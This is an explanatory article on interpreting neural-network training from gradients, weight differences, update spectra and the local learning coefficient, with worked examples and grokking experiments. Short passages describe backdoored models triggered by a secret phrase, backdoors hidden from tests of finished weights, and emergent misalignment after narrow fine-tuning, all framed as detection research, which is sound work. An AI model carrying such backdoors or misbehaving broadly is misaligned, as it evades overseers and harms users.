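# Tracking what a neural network learns from its gradients and weight changes

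## How training changes weights, and what counts as a new feature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Everything the network learns comes from these small changes, so a researcher who records them can try to work out when an ability appeared, where in the network it is, what it does and which examples produced it. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

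### Weights, activations and features

θ stands for all the network's weights, and W for the matrix of weights in one layer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. The gradient is a vector containing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. In each weight update, plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and subtracting an earlier checkpoint from a later one gives a weight difference, ΔW or Δθ.

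An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given input. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its activations vary with the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a sentence being in French or a bracket still being open. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations, in practice often a direction. The structure's strength must predict whether the property is present, and altering the structure must change what the network does.

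On that definition, a feature is new at a checkpoint if some direction meets both conditions there and none did before. It is harder to show that none did before. Barez and colleagues report that a feature's direction keeps drifting after its meaning has settled, so an old feature can have a new direction. A large weight change is also weak evidence of a new feature, since it may only strengthen one the network already had.

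Knowing which neuron changed, meaning which coordinate of a layer's activation, is not enough to tell which feature changed, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features than dimensions and stores them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then takes part in all three. This works tolerably well as long as the features rarely occur together. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and there is evidence that neurons with several meanings also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

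### One example's gradient is two vectors

Take a layer that computes y = Wx, so that each output is yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Let δᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to yᵢ. The vector δ is the error signal, which backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, passes back to the layer from the network's output. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through yᵢ, and raising it by a small amount raises yᵢ by xⱼ times that amount. The chain rule therefore gives

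∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ.

The right-hand side is an outer product, a matrix containing every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of x. It has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction. One example's gradient can therefore be described by two vectors, even if the layer has millions of weights. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) contributes its own outer product, so the gradient for a text of n tokens has rank at most n, as *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves.

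Under plain gradient descent the updates simply add up:

ΔW = −Σₜ ηₜδₜxₜᵀ.

Most methods for reading weight changes rely on this identity. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to the 1960s and show that the layer's output for a new input x is W₀x − Σₜ ηₜδₜ(xₜ·x), where W₀ is the starting matrix. Each training example contributes its error signal in proportion to the overlap between its input and x, so an example whose input was perpendicular to x contributes nothing.

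Irie and colleagues tested how much of a network's behaviour these overlaps capture. They stored all 384,000 inputs to each layer of a small digit classifier during training. For each test image, they then summed the overlaps by class, ignoring the error signals. In the last layer, the class with the largest total was the network's answer for 84.7% of the images the network classified correctly and 60.1% of those it misclassified.

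The vectors that make up a gradient can be translated into words from the model's vocabulary. Katz and colleagues did this with the gradient for training a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". They looked at a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons in each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The gradient of the MLP's input matrix contained copies of the MLP's input, which decoded to "team". The gradient of its output matrix pushed the MLP's output towards "Paris".

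Even where the identity is exact, xₜ for a layer deep in the network is the activation at step t. Later training of the earlier layers has changed the activation that the same example would produce, so older terms in the sum are expressed in an outdated representation.

### Taking a weight difference apart

A weight difference arrives as one matrix with all the products already added together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as

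ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where the vᵢ are perpendicular input directions of length one, the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the singular values σᵢ give the strength of each pairing, largest first.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs trains at a learning rate of 0.1. For ten steps its input is (1, 0) and its error signal is (−1, 0). Call this association A; the minus sign means that the loss falls as the first output rises. Each step adds 0.1 to the top left weight, which makes 1.0 in all. Three steps follow with input (0, 1) and error signal (0, −1), association B, and these add 0.3 at the bottom right. The weight difference is

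ΔW = diag(1.0, 0.3),

a matrix with those two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its SVD has a singular value of 1.0 that pairs input (1, 0) with output (1, 0), and one of 0.3 that pairs input (0, 1) with output (0, 1). Both associations come back, with their strengths, and the calculation used none of the thirteen examples.

The recovery is this clean because A and B are perpendicular in both input and output. Where learned directions overlap, a singular vector can mix several features. The idea still works well enough to be useful in real models. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned language model's weights and its base model's weights correspond to newly acquired behaviours. One of the models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger phrase switches on. Principal component analysis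 of the activations separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when given 313 triggered prompts, but failed when given ten. A direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, and computing it required no prompts.

The size of a singular value is harder to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, study a simple model that stores facts as pairs of vectors. Its gradient is a sum of outer products, each weighted by how often the query occurs and how wrong the current prediction is, so a large singular value may reflect a common fact or a badly predicted one. Two networks that compute the same function can also have different singular values, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. If a neuron passes positive values through and turns negative ones to zero, multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing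 its outgoing weights by ten changes the singular values but not the network's outputs.

### What real optimizers do to the sum

Large models hardly ever train by plain gradient descent. The common choice is Adam or its variant AdamW. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, give Adam's update in this form, with g for the current gradient:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

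vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜmₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Here v is a running average of squared gradients, unrelated to the singular vectors above, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squares, roots and divisions apply to each weight separately. The running average m is momentum, which makes an example keep moving the weights after its own step. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

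Both effects show up in the two-by-two layer. Training it for the same thirteen steps with Adam at its usual settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, with the standard correction for averages that start at zero) gives roughly diag(1.24, 0.19), compared with diag(1.0, 0.3) under plain gradient descent. Adam increased A's weight by 0.24 during the three steps in which only B appeared. If B's error signal had been ten times weaker, Adam would still have moved B's weight by 0.19, while plain gradient descent would have moved it by 0.03.

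AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, separates this shrinkage from the gradient step, so this part of the update does not come from any training example.

The separate contributions to training can still be tracked. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits an AdamW step exactly into the move the stored averages would produce if the current gradient were zero, the extra move due to the current gradient, and the weight decay. Over a whole training run, *ExPLAIND* (2025) exactly decomposes the final prediction into contributions from examples and steps, plus a term for weight decay.

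Estimates of a training example's effect can be much less accurate when they ignore the optimizer's actual update rule. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted how the final loss would change if one example were left out of one training step, and compared the predictions with actual retraining. For the language model GPT-2, trained with AdamW, predictions that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the retraining results, while predictions that followed AdamW's equations reached 0.83.

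Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, distorts strengths in another way, by setting every nonzero singular value of the momentum-averaged gradient to one before taking the step. Without momentum, a batch that contained A and B in a ratio of ten to three would move both weights equally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon leaves weight matrices with more even singular values than Adam does. With Muon, the order of the singular values is therefore a poorer guide to what was most common in the data.

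### Four tasks

"Tracking what a network learns" covers four tasks, and the two-by-two layer shows how they differ. Dating a change means finding when it began, which for B is step 11. Locating it means finding the layer, neuron or direction involved, which for B is the bottom right weight. Reading it means working out what it does. After B, an input along (0, 1) raises the second output. Tracing it to data means identifying the examples responsible, which for B are the last three.

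The tasks require different records. Two sets of weights are enough to locate a change and start interpreting it. Dating B also requires checkpoints from in between, because under plain gradient descent the same thirteen products give the same sum in any order. Tracing requires those checkpoints, the training examples and, under Adam, the optimizer's running averages.

Networks often learn at an uneven pace, which is the main reason to work out when they learned something. A transition is a short stretch of training in which a behaviour or an internal structure changes much faster than before or after. Even a network of purely linear layers can learn in stages. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives equations in which the update to each layer depends on the current weights of the other, and the network tends to learn stronger patterns in the data before weaker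 ones.

The overall loss can hide such steps because it combines many skills that the model learns at different times. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by looking back to its earlier occurrence. In one set of language models, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of long contexts improved sharply over the same period, but the loss curve showed only a small bump.

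In grokking, the extreme case, a network fits its training data early and succeeds on unseen data only much later. The standard example is a small network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It soon gets every training sum right, but its accuracy on new sums stays near chance for many more steps and then rises sharply. During the plateau, the weights gradually form a circuit for the general method. Accuracy jumps when this circuit takes over and training removes the memorised answers. Someone tracking only test accuracy would therefore date the circuit's formation too late. Researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in narrow tasks like this one, and nobody has shown that the numbers from these tasks apply to the training of large language models.

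### Why the finished model is not enough

Structures can disappear before training ends. Small transformers trained on synthetic sequences learned to pick up a pattern from the prompt, then lost that ability and came to rely on answers stored in the weights, while the loss was still falling. Barez and colleagues also describe induction heads that later turned into components with a different function. Someone who examines only the last checkpoint will miss the lost ability and may mistake where the surviving component came from.

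Training also allows experiments that can't be done on a finished model. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model now relies on that head for an ability. To test whether the formation of these heads produced the ability, researchers changed the architecture so that the necessary circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

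Finally, the weights at the end of training may not show everything that happened during it. If the two-by-two layer went through ten more steps with A's input and the opposite error signal, plain gradient descent would cancel A exactly. ΔW would then contain only B, though a checkpoint from step 10 would still show A. Milder versions of this occur in real networks. A 2023 experiment recorded every gradient of a small language model and found neurons whose role the model's activations had not revealed.

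Backdoors are the most worrying case. Cryptographers have shown that someone can plant a backdoor in certain kinds of model so that no efficient test of the finished weights will find it. If training produced something similar on its own, the sequence of weight updates might be the only evidence of it, and no one yet knows whether anyone could recognise it there.

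## Dating a change from gradient norms and successive weight updates

The easiest record of training to keep is the size of the gradient at each step, which is a single number. Many training programs already compute it so that they can scale down unusually large gradients. For a fuller record, one can save the last ten or twenty weight updates and measure how many different directions they take. Either record can show the approximate step at which training changed.

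### The size of the gradient

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes:

‖g‖ = √(Σᵢ gᵢ²).

Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, one step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If every step uses all the training data, the gradient norm therefore peaks when the loss is falling fastest.

A network with only two weights shows how such a peak arises. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and must learn to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the output is ab and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −(1 − ab) times the other weight. If both weights start at 0.01, the gradient norm is only 0.014, although the output is almost completely wrong. As each weight grows, it makes the other's slope steeper, and the norm climbs to 0.54 when ab reaches 1/3. The shrinking error then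 brings the norm back towards zero. The output changes fastest a little later, when ab is 1/2, so even in this simple network the peak gives only an approximate date for the change in behaviour.

Training can change what a network learns without changing the gradient norm. In the two-by-two layer of the previous section, training switches from association A to association B at step 11. Every gradient before and after the switch has a norm of 1, so a plot of the norm is flat. Only the direction changes. The gradient at step 11 is perpendicular to the one at step 10.

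The gradient norm can also change when the network is learning nothing new. Each step normally uses a small random batch of m examples, so the expected squared norm is ‖ḡ‖² + s²/m, where ḡ is the average gradient over all the data and s² is the total variance of the single-example gradients. In large models the second term can be larger than the first, and it rises whenever the data become more varied or the batches get smaller.

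One remedy is to average the gradients over many steps before measuring their size. Gradients that alternate between +1 and −1 each have a norm of 1 but average to nearly 0, while a persistent direction remains in the average. *ILDR* (2026), which looks for early signs of grokking, describes this smoothed signal growing as generalisation begins and successive gradients start to point in similar directions, then shrinking as training converges. Adam's momentum is already such an average, though at the usual settings it covers only about ten steps.

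### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on its weights. Take an input x, draw an answer y at random from the model's own predicted probabilities, and let s be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. The Fisher information matrix is the average

F = E[ssᵀ].

If the weights move by a small vector d, the model's predictions change by about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix and the change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. F has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to store, so a practical record keeps only its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace equals E‖s‖², the average squared norm of s, where s is the gradient of the log-probability of an output sampled from the model.

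The trace of the Fisher information differs from the gradient norm in a training log in two ways. The trace squares each example's gradient before averaging, so gradients that cancel in a batch still count. Two examples with gradients +1 and −1 give a batch gradient of zero but a mean square of 1. The trace also uses answers drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the correct answers. Suppose a model with one weight has to answer yes or no to an input of 1, and gives "yes" a probability p. Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the correct answer is "no", the squared gradient of the loss at p = 0.99 is about 0.98. The trace can therefore fall just because the model has become more confident, even if its answers are wrong.

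Many researchers use the correct answers instead of randomly drawn ones and call the result the empirical Fisher. Anyone training with Adam can use a substitute that takes even less computation. Summing the entries of Adam's running average v gives a running average of the squared batch-gradient norm, which dates a change, and summing them layer by layer also shows roughly where the change happened. Fisher information is closely related to the curvature of the loss. The next section covers other measures of the loss surface, such as the local learning coefficient.

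### Emergent misalignment

Safety researchers would particularly like to date the onset of emergent misalignment, the misbehaviour in unrelated areas that sometimes follows fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found the effect consistently across random seeds in only two of the twelve open models they tested. They compared fine-tuning checkpoints and found that the broad misbehaviour appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task.

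The gradient comes from the loss on the narrow task, so its norm should be largest while the model is learning that task quickly, before the misalignment appears. A researcher who dated the misalignment by the largest gradient would therefore choose too early a checkpoint. To date the misalignment itself, the researcher has to test the checkpoints with questions outside the training task.

Peaks can also simply reflect a change in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial data, then on safe data, then on risky data again. The gradient norm spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, where they had switched the data. A spike at an unexpected step is a reason to check the data order first.

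The norm was also lower throughout the safe phase. The researchers suggest that the model may resist misalignment, so risky data require larger updates. A simpler explanation is that the model already assigned higher probability to the safe answers, which makes the errors smaller, but we can't tell from the norm alone which explanation is right.

### From single gradients to a window of updates

The two-by-two layer showed that a change can be visible in the gradient's direction but not its size. A series of 2026 papers by Yongzhong Xu follows the directions of many successive weight updates at once. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) gives the definitions.

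The update at step t is dₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, one long vector covering all the weights under study. In most of the experiments, t counts saved checkpoints, so each dₜ is the sum of many training steps. The last n updates form the rows of a matrix X, whose singular values show how many directions the updates span. If all n updates point in the same direction, only the largest singular value, σ₁, is above zero, and if they point in three perpendicular directions, three singular values are above zero.

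X can have over a hundred million columns, but there is no need to decompose it directly. The Gram matrix

G = XXᵀ, with entries Gᵢⱼ = dᵢ·dⱼ,

has only n rows and n columns. Its eigenvalues λₖ, the factors by which it stretches its own preferred directions, are exactly σₖ². The researcher computes them, moves the window forward by one update and repeats.

Suppose a network has three weights and the window holds the updates (4, 3, 1), (4, −3, 1) and (4, 0, −2). All three change the first weight by the same amount but differ in how they change the other two. Their dot products give a Gram matrix with rows (26, 8, 14), (8, 26, 14) and (14, 14, 20). Its eigenvalues are 48, 18 and 6, and their square roots, 6.9, 4.2 and 2.4, are the singular values of the matrix of updates.

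Later in training, the window holds (4, 1, 0.5), (4, −1, 0.5) and (4, 0, −1). The shared movement is as strong as before, but the updates differ less from one another, and the eigenvalues are now 48, 2 and 1.5. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues has shrunk by a factor of 24, from 12 to 0.5.

Xu tracks this gap because it determines how well defined the second direction is. When two eigenvalues are close, a small disturbance can rotate their directions into each other. A theorem by Davis and Kahan bounds the rotation by the size of the disturbance divided by the gap.

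How much the gap falls depends on how it is defined. Measured between singular values instead of eigenvalues, the gap in the example shrinks from 1.79 to 0.19, a factor of only 9.5. Two papers by Xu measure the same gap but write it differently. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) defines it as σ₂² − σ₃². *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) defines it as σ₂ − σ₃, where σ stands for the eigenvalues of G, which are already squares.

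A more serious problem is that the gap shrinks whenever the updates get smaller. Dividing every update in the first window by five leaves all the directions unchanged but divides the eigenvalues by 25, so the gap falls from 12 to 0.48, as large a fall as in the second window. The ratio σ₂/σ₃ avoids this problem, since it stays at 1.73 when the updates shrink and drops to 1.15 in the second window.

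### The grokking experiments

Xu's main experiment trained a small transformer with about 290,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97, using half of all possible pairs of numbers. Xu tried six operations with three random seeds each, with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the network eventually generalised on a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b². It never generalised on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

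For the four successful operations, Xu computed the gap over windows of ten updates to the attention weights. In all 12 runs, the gap fell before the network generalised, by a factor of 15 to 111, with an average of 40. In one run on addition, for example, it fell from 14.4 to 0.13. In the 12 matching runs without weight decay, the network memorised the training pairs, and the gap stayed high in all but one.

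That exception is hard to classify. The grokking paper attributes it to a late event at step 41,700 in a run without weight decay. Xu counts no failures among the 12 runs without weight decay, and instead assigns an event at the same step to one of the operations that never generalise. Including the 12 runs on those operations, this gives one failure in 24 controls. But Xu also describes the exception as a run on a² + b² that did generalise, very late. If so, the fall was a correct detection, not a false alarm. The same paper elsewhere gives the false-alarm rate as zero.

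The choice of controls matters more than the exact count. The 12 matched controls differ from the successful runs in weight decay, which changes the updates directly. At Xu's settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, or about 10% over 100 steps. If the gradients vanished, every update would point from the current weights straight towards zero, so all the updates in a window would share one direction and the gap would close without any learning. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports a change of this kind in practice. At grokking, weight decay replaces the gradient as the main contributor to the leading update direction.

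Well before generalisation, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values, which Xu weights by their strength, averaged 1.40 in the runs that would later generalise and 2.83 in the controls. Weight decay may also explain this difference, so the ratio may not predict grokking.

The six runs on the two harder operations with weight decay are a better comparison, because they had the same optimizer settings and still failed to generalise. Their gap shrank by a factor of only 1.5 on average, with the one disputed exception. This is the best evidence that the signal is related to generalisation, though it comes from only two operations.

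Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, repeated the measurement on two other tasks. In Dyck-1, a network with 150,000 weights reads a string of brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is. In SCAN, a network with 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The gap shrank in all six successful runs, by factors of 48, 47 and 4.5 on Dyck-1 and 50, 31 and 49.5 on SCAN. None of the six controls without weight decay generalised. Xu notes that the gap also shrank in these controls, but gradually.

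These runs had few checkpoints before grokking, so the windows held only three updates for Dyck-1 and five for SCAN. Xu retrained two of the networks with more frequent checkpoints, and their gaps fluctuated along the way. The smooth decline in the other four may be partly due to sparse sampling.

Each of these falls is measured from the highest gap before grokking to the gap at the grokking step. Calculating it therefore requires knowing when grokking occurs, which is what an early warning would have to predict. The gap at the grokking step also comes from the middle of the transition, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of grokking metrics, warns that such values may not have settled.

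The order of events also varies between tasks when Xu measures the weight matrices instead of their updates. In one addition run, the gap between the second and third singular values began to shrink at step 1,400, and the network generalised at step 3,100. On Dyck-1 and SCAN, the corresponding gap shrank only after the network had generalised.

### A detector with a fixed threshold

A practical detector has to flag a change using only past data. Xu (2026) tested one in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* on a simpler network that learned addition modulo 71. The network had a single hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, each of which squared its input.

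This detector follows the ratio of the second to the third eigenvalue over windows of 20 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. It computes the average slope of the ratio's logarithm over the last 25 epochs and fires when the slope exceeds 0.04. If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.04 means the ratio grew about 2.7-fold in those 25 epochs. Xu ignored the first 100 epochs, while the window was filling and the early transient was passing.

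The detector fired in all 15 runs that grokked, at a median epoch of 174, and in none of the 15 controls without weight decay. Afterwards the ratio was about 300 in the runs that grokked and 1.3 in the controls. But the detector fired about 35 epochs after accuracy on unseen sums had reached 99%, so a plot of test accuracy had already shown the transition.

In one of these runs, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues and their ratio moved in opposite directions. Between epochs 100 and 200, the gap fell by a factor of about 120 while the ratio rose from 27 to 212, because both eigenvalues shrank and the third shrank faster. In the control, which never generalised, even the largest eigenvalue was below 0.001 by epoch 300, so the gap had almost vanished there too. A detector based on a closing gap could therefore have failed on the same runs in which the ratio worked perfectly.

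The detector stopped working when Xu changed the activation function to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The networks still grokked, reaching 99% accuracy at a median epoch of 530, but the detector did not fire in any of the 15 runs. One direction dominated the updates throughout, so the second and third eigenvalues never separated. Xu suggested that the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second might work for ReLU, but did not develop that detector.

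Something similar nevertheless happened inside both kinds of network. A theorem by Yuandong Tian predicts that training pushes apart hidden neurons that have learned similar features at a certain stage of grokking. Xu checked the sign of this effect for the 200 most similar pairs of neurons. With squaring, the theorem gave the right sign for 86.5% of pairs at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. With ReLU, in the one run Xu checked, it was right for every pair by epoch 500. The detector thus picked up a clear trace of the same mechanism in the updates of one network but not the other, so the lack of a signal does not show that a network learned nothing new.

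The detector's accuracy also depends on the window length. In a test with three seeds per condition, windows of 20 or 30 epochs separated the successful runs from the controls perfectly. With windows of 10 epochs, the detector fired in all three controls and only one successful run. Xu explains that the transition takes about 25 epochs, so a shorter window picks up noise. Someone watching for an unknown transition would not know its length in advance.

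The ratio also varies with weight decay and probably with the time of measurement. In a separate sweep of 600-epoch runs, the median late ratio ranged from 7 to about 1,900 across the four weight-decay settings at which the networks grokked. The lowest value came from the setting used in the main experiment, which had given a ratio of about 300 between epochs 200 and 400, so the signature may fade as training continues.

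### What the leading directions contain

A change in the spectrum indicates when the network changed, and the singular vectors of X give directions in weight space. The strongest directions do not necessarily represent the new ability. Xu examined what these directions do in the modular-arithmetic transformers.

The leading directions did not belong to any particular component. The largest share of a direction's squared length that Xu found in one attention head (one of the parallel units through which a transformer moves information between positions) was about 14%, barely more than the 12.5% expected from an even spread over eight heads. Moving the weights along a leading direction disturbed the activations in about 40 of 128 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of activation features, linked the leading directions to shared features no more than it did random directions.

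To find which inputs each direction affected most, Xu moved the weights slightly along the direction and measured how far the activations moved for each pair of numbers. For addition, the effect rose and fell in a wave of 25 or 26 cycles as the sum a + b ran from 0 to 96. A single frequency accounted for 16% to 40% of the variation, compared with 2% if it were spread evenly over all frequencies. Earlier studies had found that trained networks use waves of this kind to do modular addition.

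Xu had to know roughly what to look for to recognise the pattern. For multiplication, it appeared only after Xu reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The leading frequency's share in the strongest direction then rose from 5% to 32%. For subtraction, the strongest directions were no more wave-like than the weaker ones, and for a² + b², none of five mathematical descriptions revealed a dominant pattern. Nobody knows which description would reveal the pattern in a language model learning grammar or deception.

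Small movements outside the main directions can also be essential. In the same transformers, Xu found 16 directions that captured most of the movement of the attention weights over a training run. Xu trained the networks again and, after step 500, removed some or all of the component of each gradient that lay outside those directions. Removing three quarters of it delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented generalisation in all 12 runs. A method that ranks directions by their strength may therefore miss some that are needed for generalisation.

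### Larger models and outside tests

The largest networks in Xu's studies are small by current standards. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) applied the method to a 51-million-parameter model, trained with four seeds on simple children's stories, and to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The series has no published results for large-scale pretraining.

Storage would not be the main obstacle, since ten updates of GPT-2 take up about five gigabytes and a random projection can compress each of them to 100 numbers. In the story model, this compression changed the ratio σ₂/σ₃ by 7.4% on average and by 20% at most.

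In the story model, σ₂/σ₃ rose during the rapid early learning, stayed high for a while and collapsed around step 7,500 in all four seeds. The loss on held-out text levelled off at about the same time. A simpler measure, the length of the average update, tracked that loss better than σ₂/σ₃ did in two seeds and worse in the other two. Each window covered 2,000 of the 10,000 training steps, which limits how precisely the change can be dated.

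In GPT-2, a different ratio, σ₃/σ₄, had the strongest correlation with the held-out loss, at 0.87, while σ₂/σ₃ had the weakest, at 0.21. Xu interprets this as the method adapting to a larger model. But Xu identified the useful ratio after training, by comparing all of them with the loss, which someone monitoring a new run could not do.

The window length also changed which signal seemed to come first. In GPT-2, the loss led the spectrum by one checkpoint with windows of ten updates, but the spectrum led by two checkpoints with windows of thirty. Xu attributes this to longer windows taking in more of the training history. It may instead come from how the windows are labeled. Xu's definition labels each window by its first update, so if the plots use that label, a longer window includes more updates from after the plotted point, and this alone could make the spectrum appear to lead.

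Xu's clearest success in GPT-2 was detecting a switch from one collection of web text to another at step 17,800. Three statistical tests placed the change within 200 to 400 steps (one or two checkpoints). But the learning-rate schedule changed at the same step, so the tests may have detected the new schedule, the new data or both.

All the update-spectrum results described here come from Xu, and no separate group appears to have replicated them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It predicts when abilities will appear during individual training runs, and it included a related spectral indicator that needed no labelled data but failed a confirmation test. A convincing test of Xu's method would fix the gap or ratio, the window and the threshold before training begins, then compare the resulting alarms with those from the gradient norm, which takes much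 less compute.

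## Measuring the loss surface around each checkpoint

Gradients and update spectra describe how the weights move. Researchers can also study the point the weights have reached by shifting a checkpoint's weights slightly in many directions and measuring how much the loss rises. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and this freedom changes as the network learns. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with this property, measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

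### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below a small threshold ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second interval is ten times as long. The exponent of ε is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the LLC, because lowering the threshold does not shrink its interval.

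With many weights, length becomes volume. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters much less. If the data pin down all d weights independently, λ is d/2. Weights that can compensate for each other lower it. The loss (u + v)², for example, has an LLC of only 1/2, since raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing.

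The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, can miss a weight's effect on the loss. If the loss is w⁴, its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, just as it would be for a weight with no effect.

### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimate based on random samples:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

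Here w* is the checkpoint, L is the average loss over n examples, and E is an average over nearby weights drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss, and a larger β strengthens this preference. The second term keeps the samples near the checkpoint, more tightly as γ increases. With γ = 0, the average loss over the samples is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying these averages by nβ gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

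The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. If u is the current displacement from the checkpoint, each step computes

u ← u − (η/2)(nβg + γu) + √η ξ,

where g is the gradient on a small batch, η is the step size and ξ is a vector of random normal numbers. The gradient pushes the weights downhill, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them wandering. After many steps, one averages the losses along the path.

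The settings nβ and γ affect the estimate even when the sampling works perfectly. For the loss w², the estimate is nβ/(2nβ + γ), so if nβ and γ are both 100, it is 1/3 instead of the true value of 1/2. A mid-training checkpoint is also not a minimum, so the sampler may find weights with a lower loss and return a negative estimate, even though a true LLC is never negative.

### Five stages in a small transformer

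The best-known application is by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and about 3 million weights on ordinary text, and estimated the LLC throughout the run. They used several plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then checked what the model had learned in each.

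| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned to predict from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of its context |
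| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. The method's main attraction is that researchers can use it without any prior idea of what the model will learn. But Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce a plateau, and they did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour or vice versa.

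Bayesian statistics gives some reason to expect stages. The preferred region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the LLC. If one solution has a loss 0.02 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher, the simpler solution is preferred up to about 4,200 examples, and the more accurate one is preferred after that. This is only an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. It also describes jumps to a higher LLC, whereas the measured LLC fell during LM3.

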